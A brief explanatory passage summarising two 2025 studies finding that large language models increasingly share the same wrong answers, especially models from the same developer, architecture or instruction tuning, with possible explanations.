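Models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were accurate overall, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models improved, especially among instruction-tuned models. Better models may make similar mistakes without copying one another, perhaps because the questions they still get wrong have the same tempting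 wrong answers. Training on the same chatbot text could explain why the trend is stronger in instruction-tuned models, but so could similar tuning methods.
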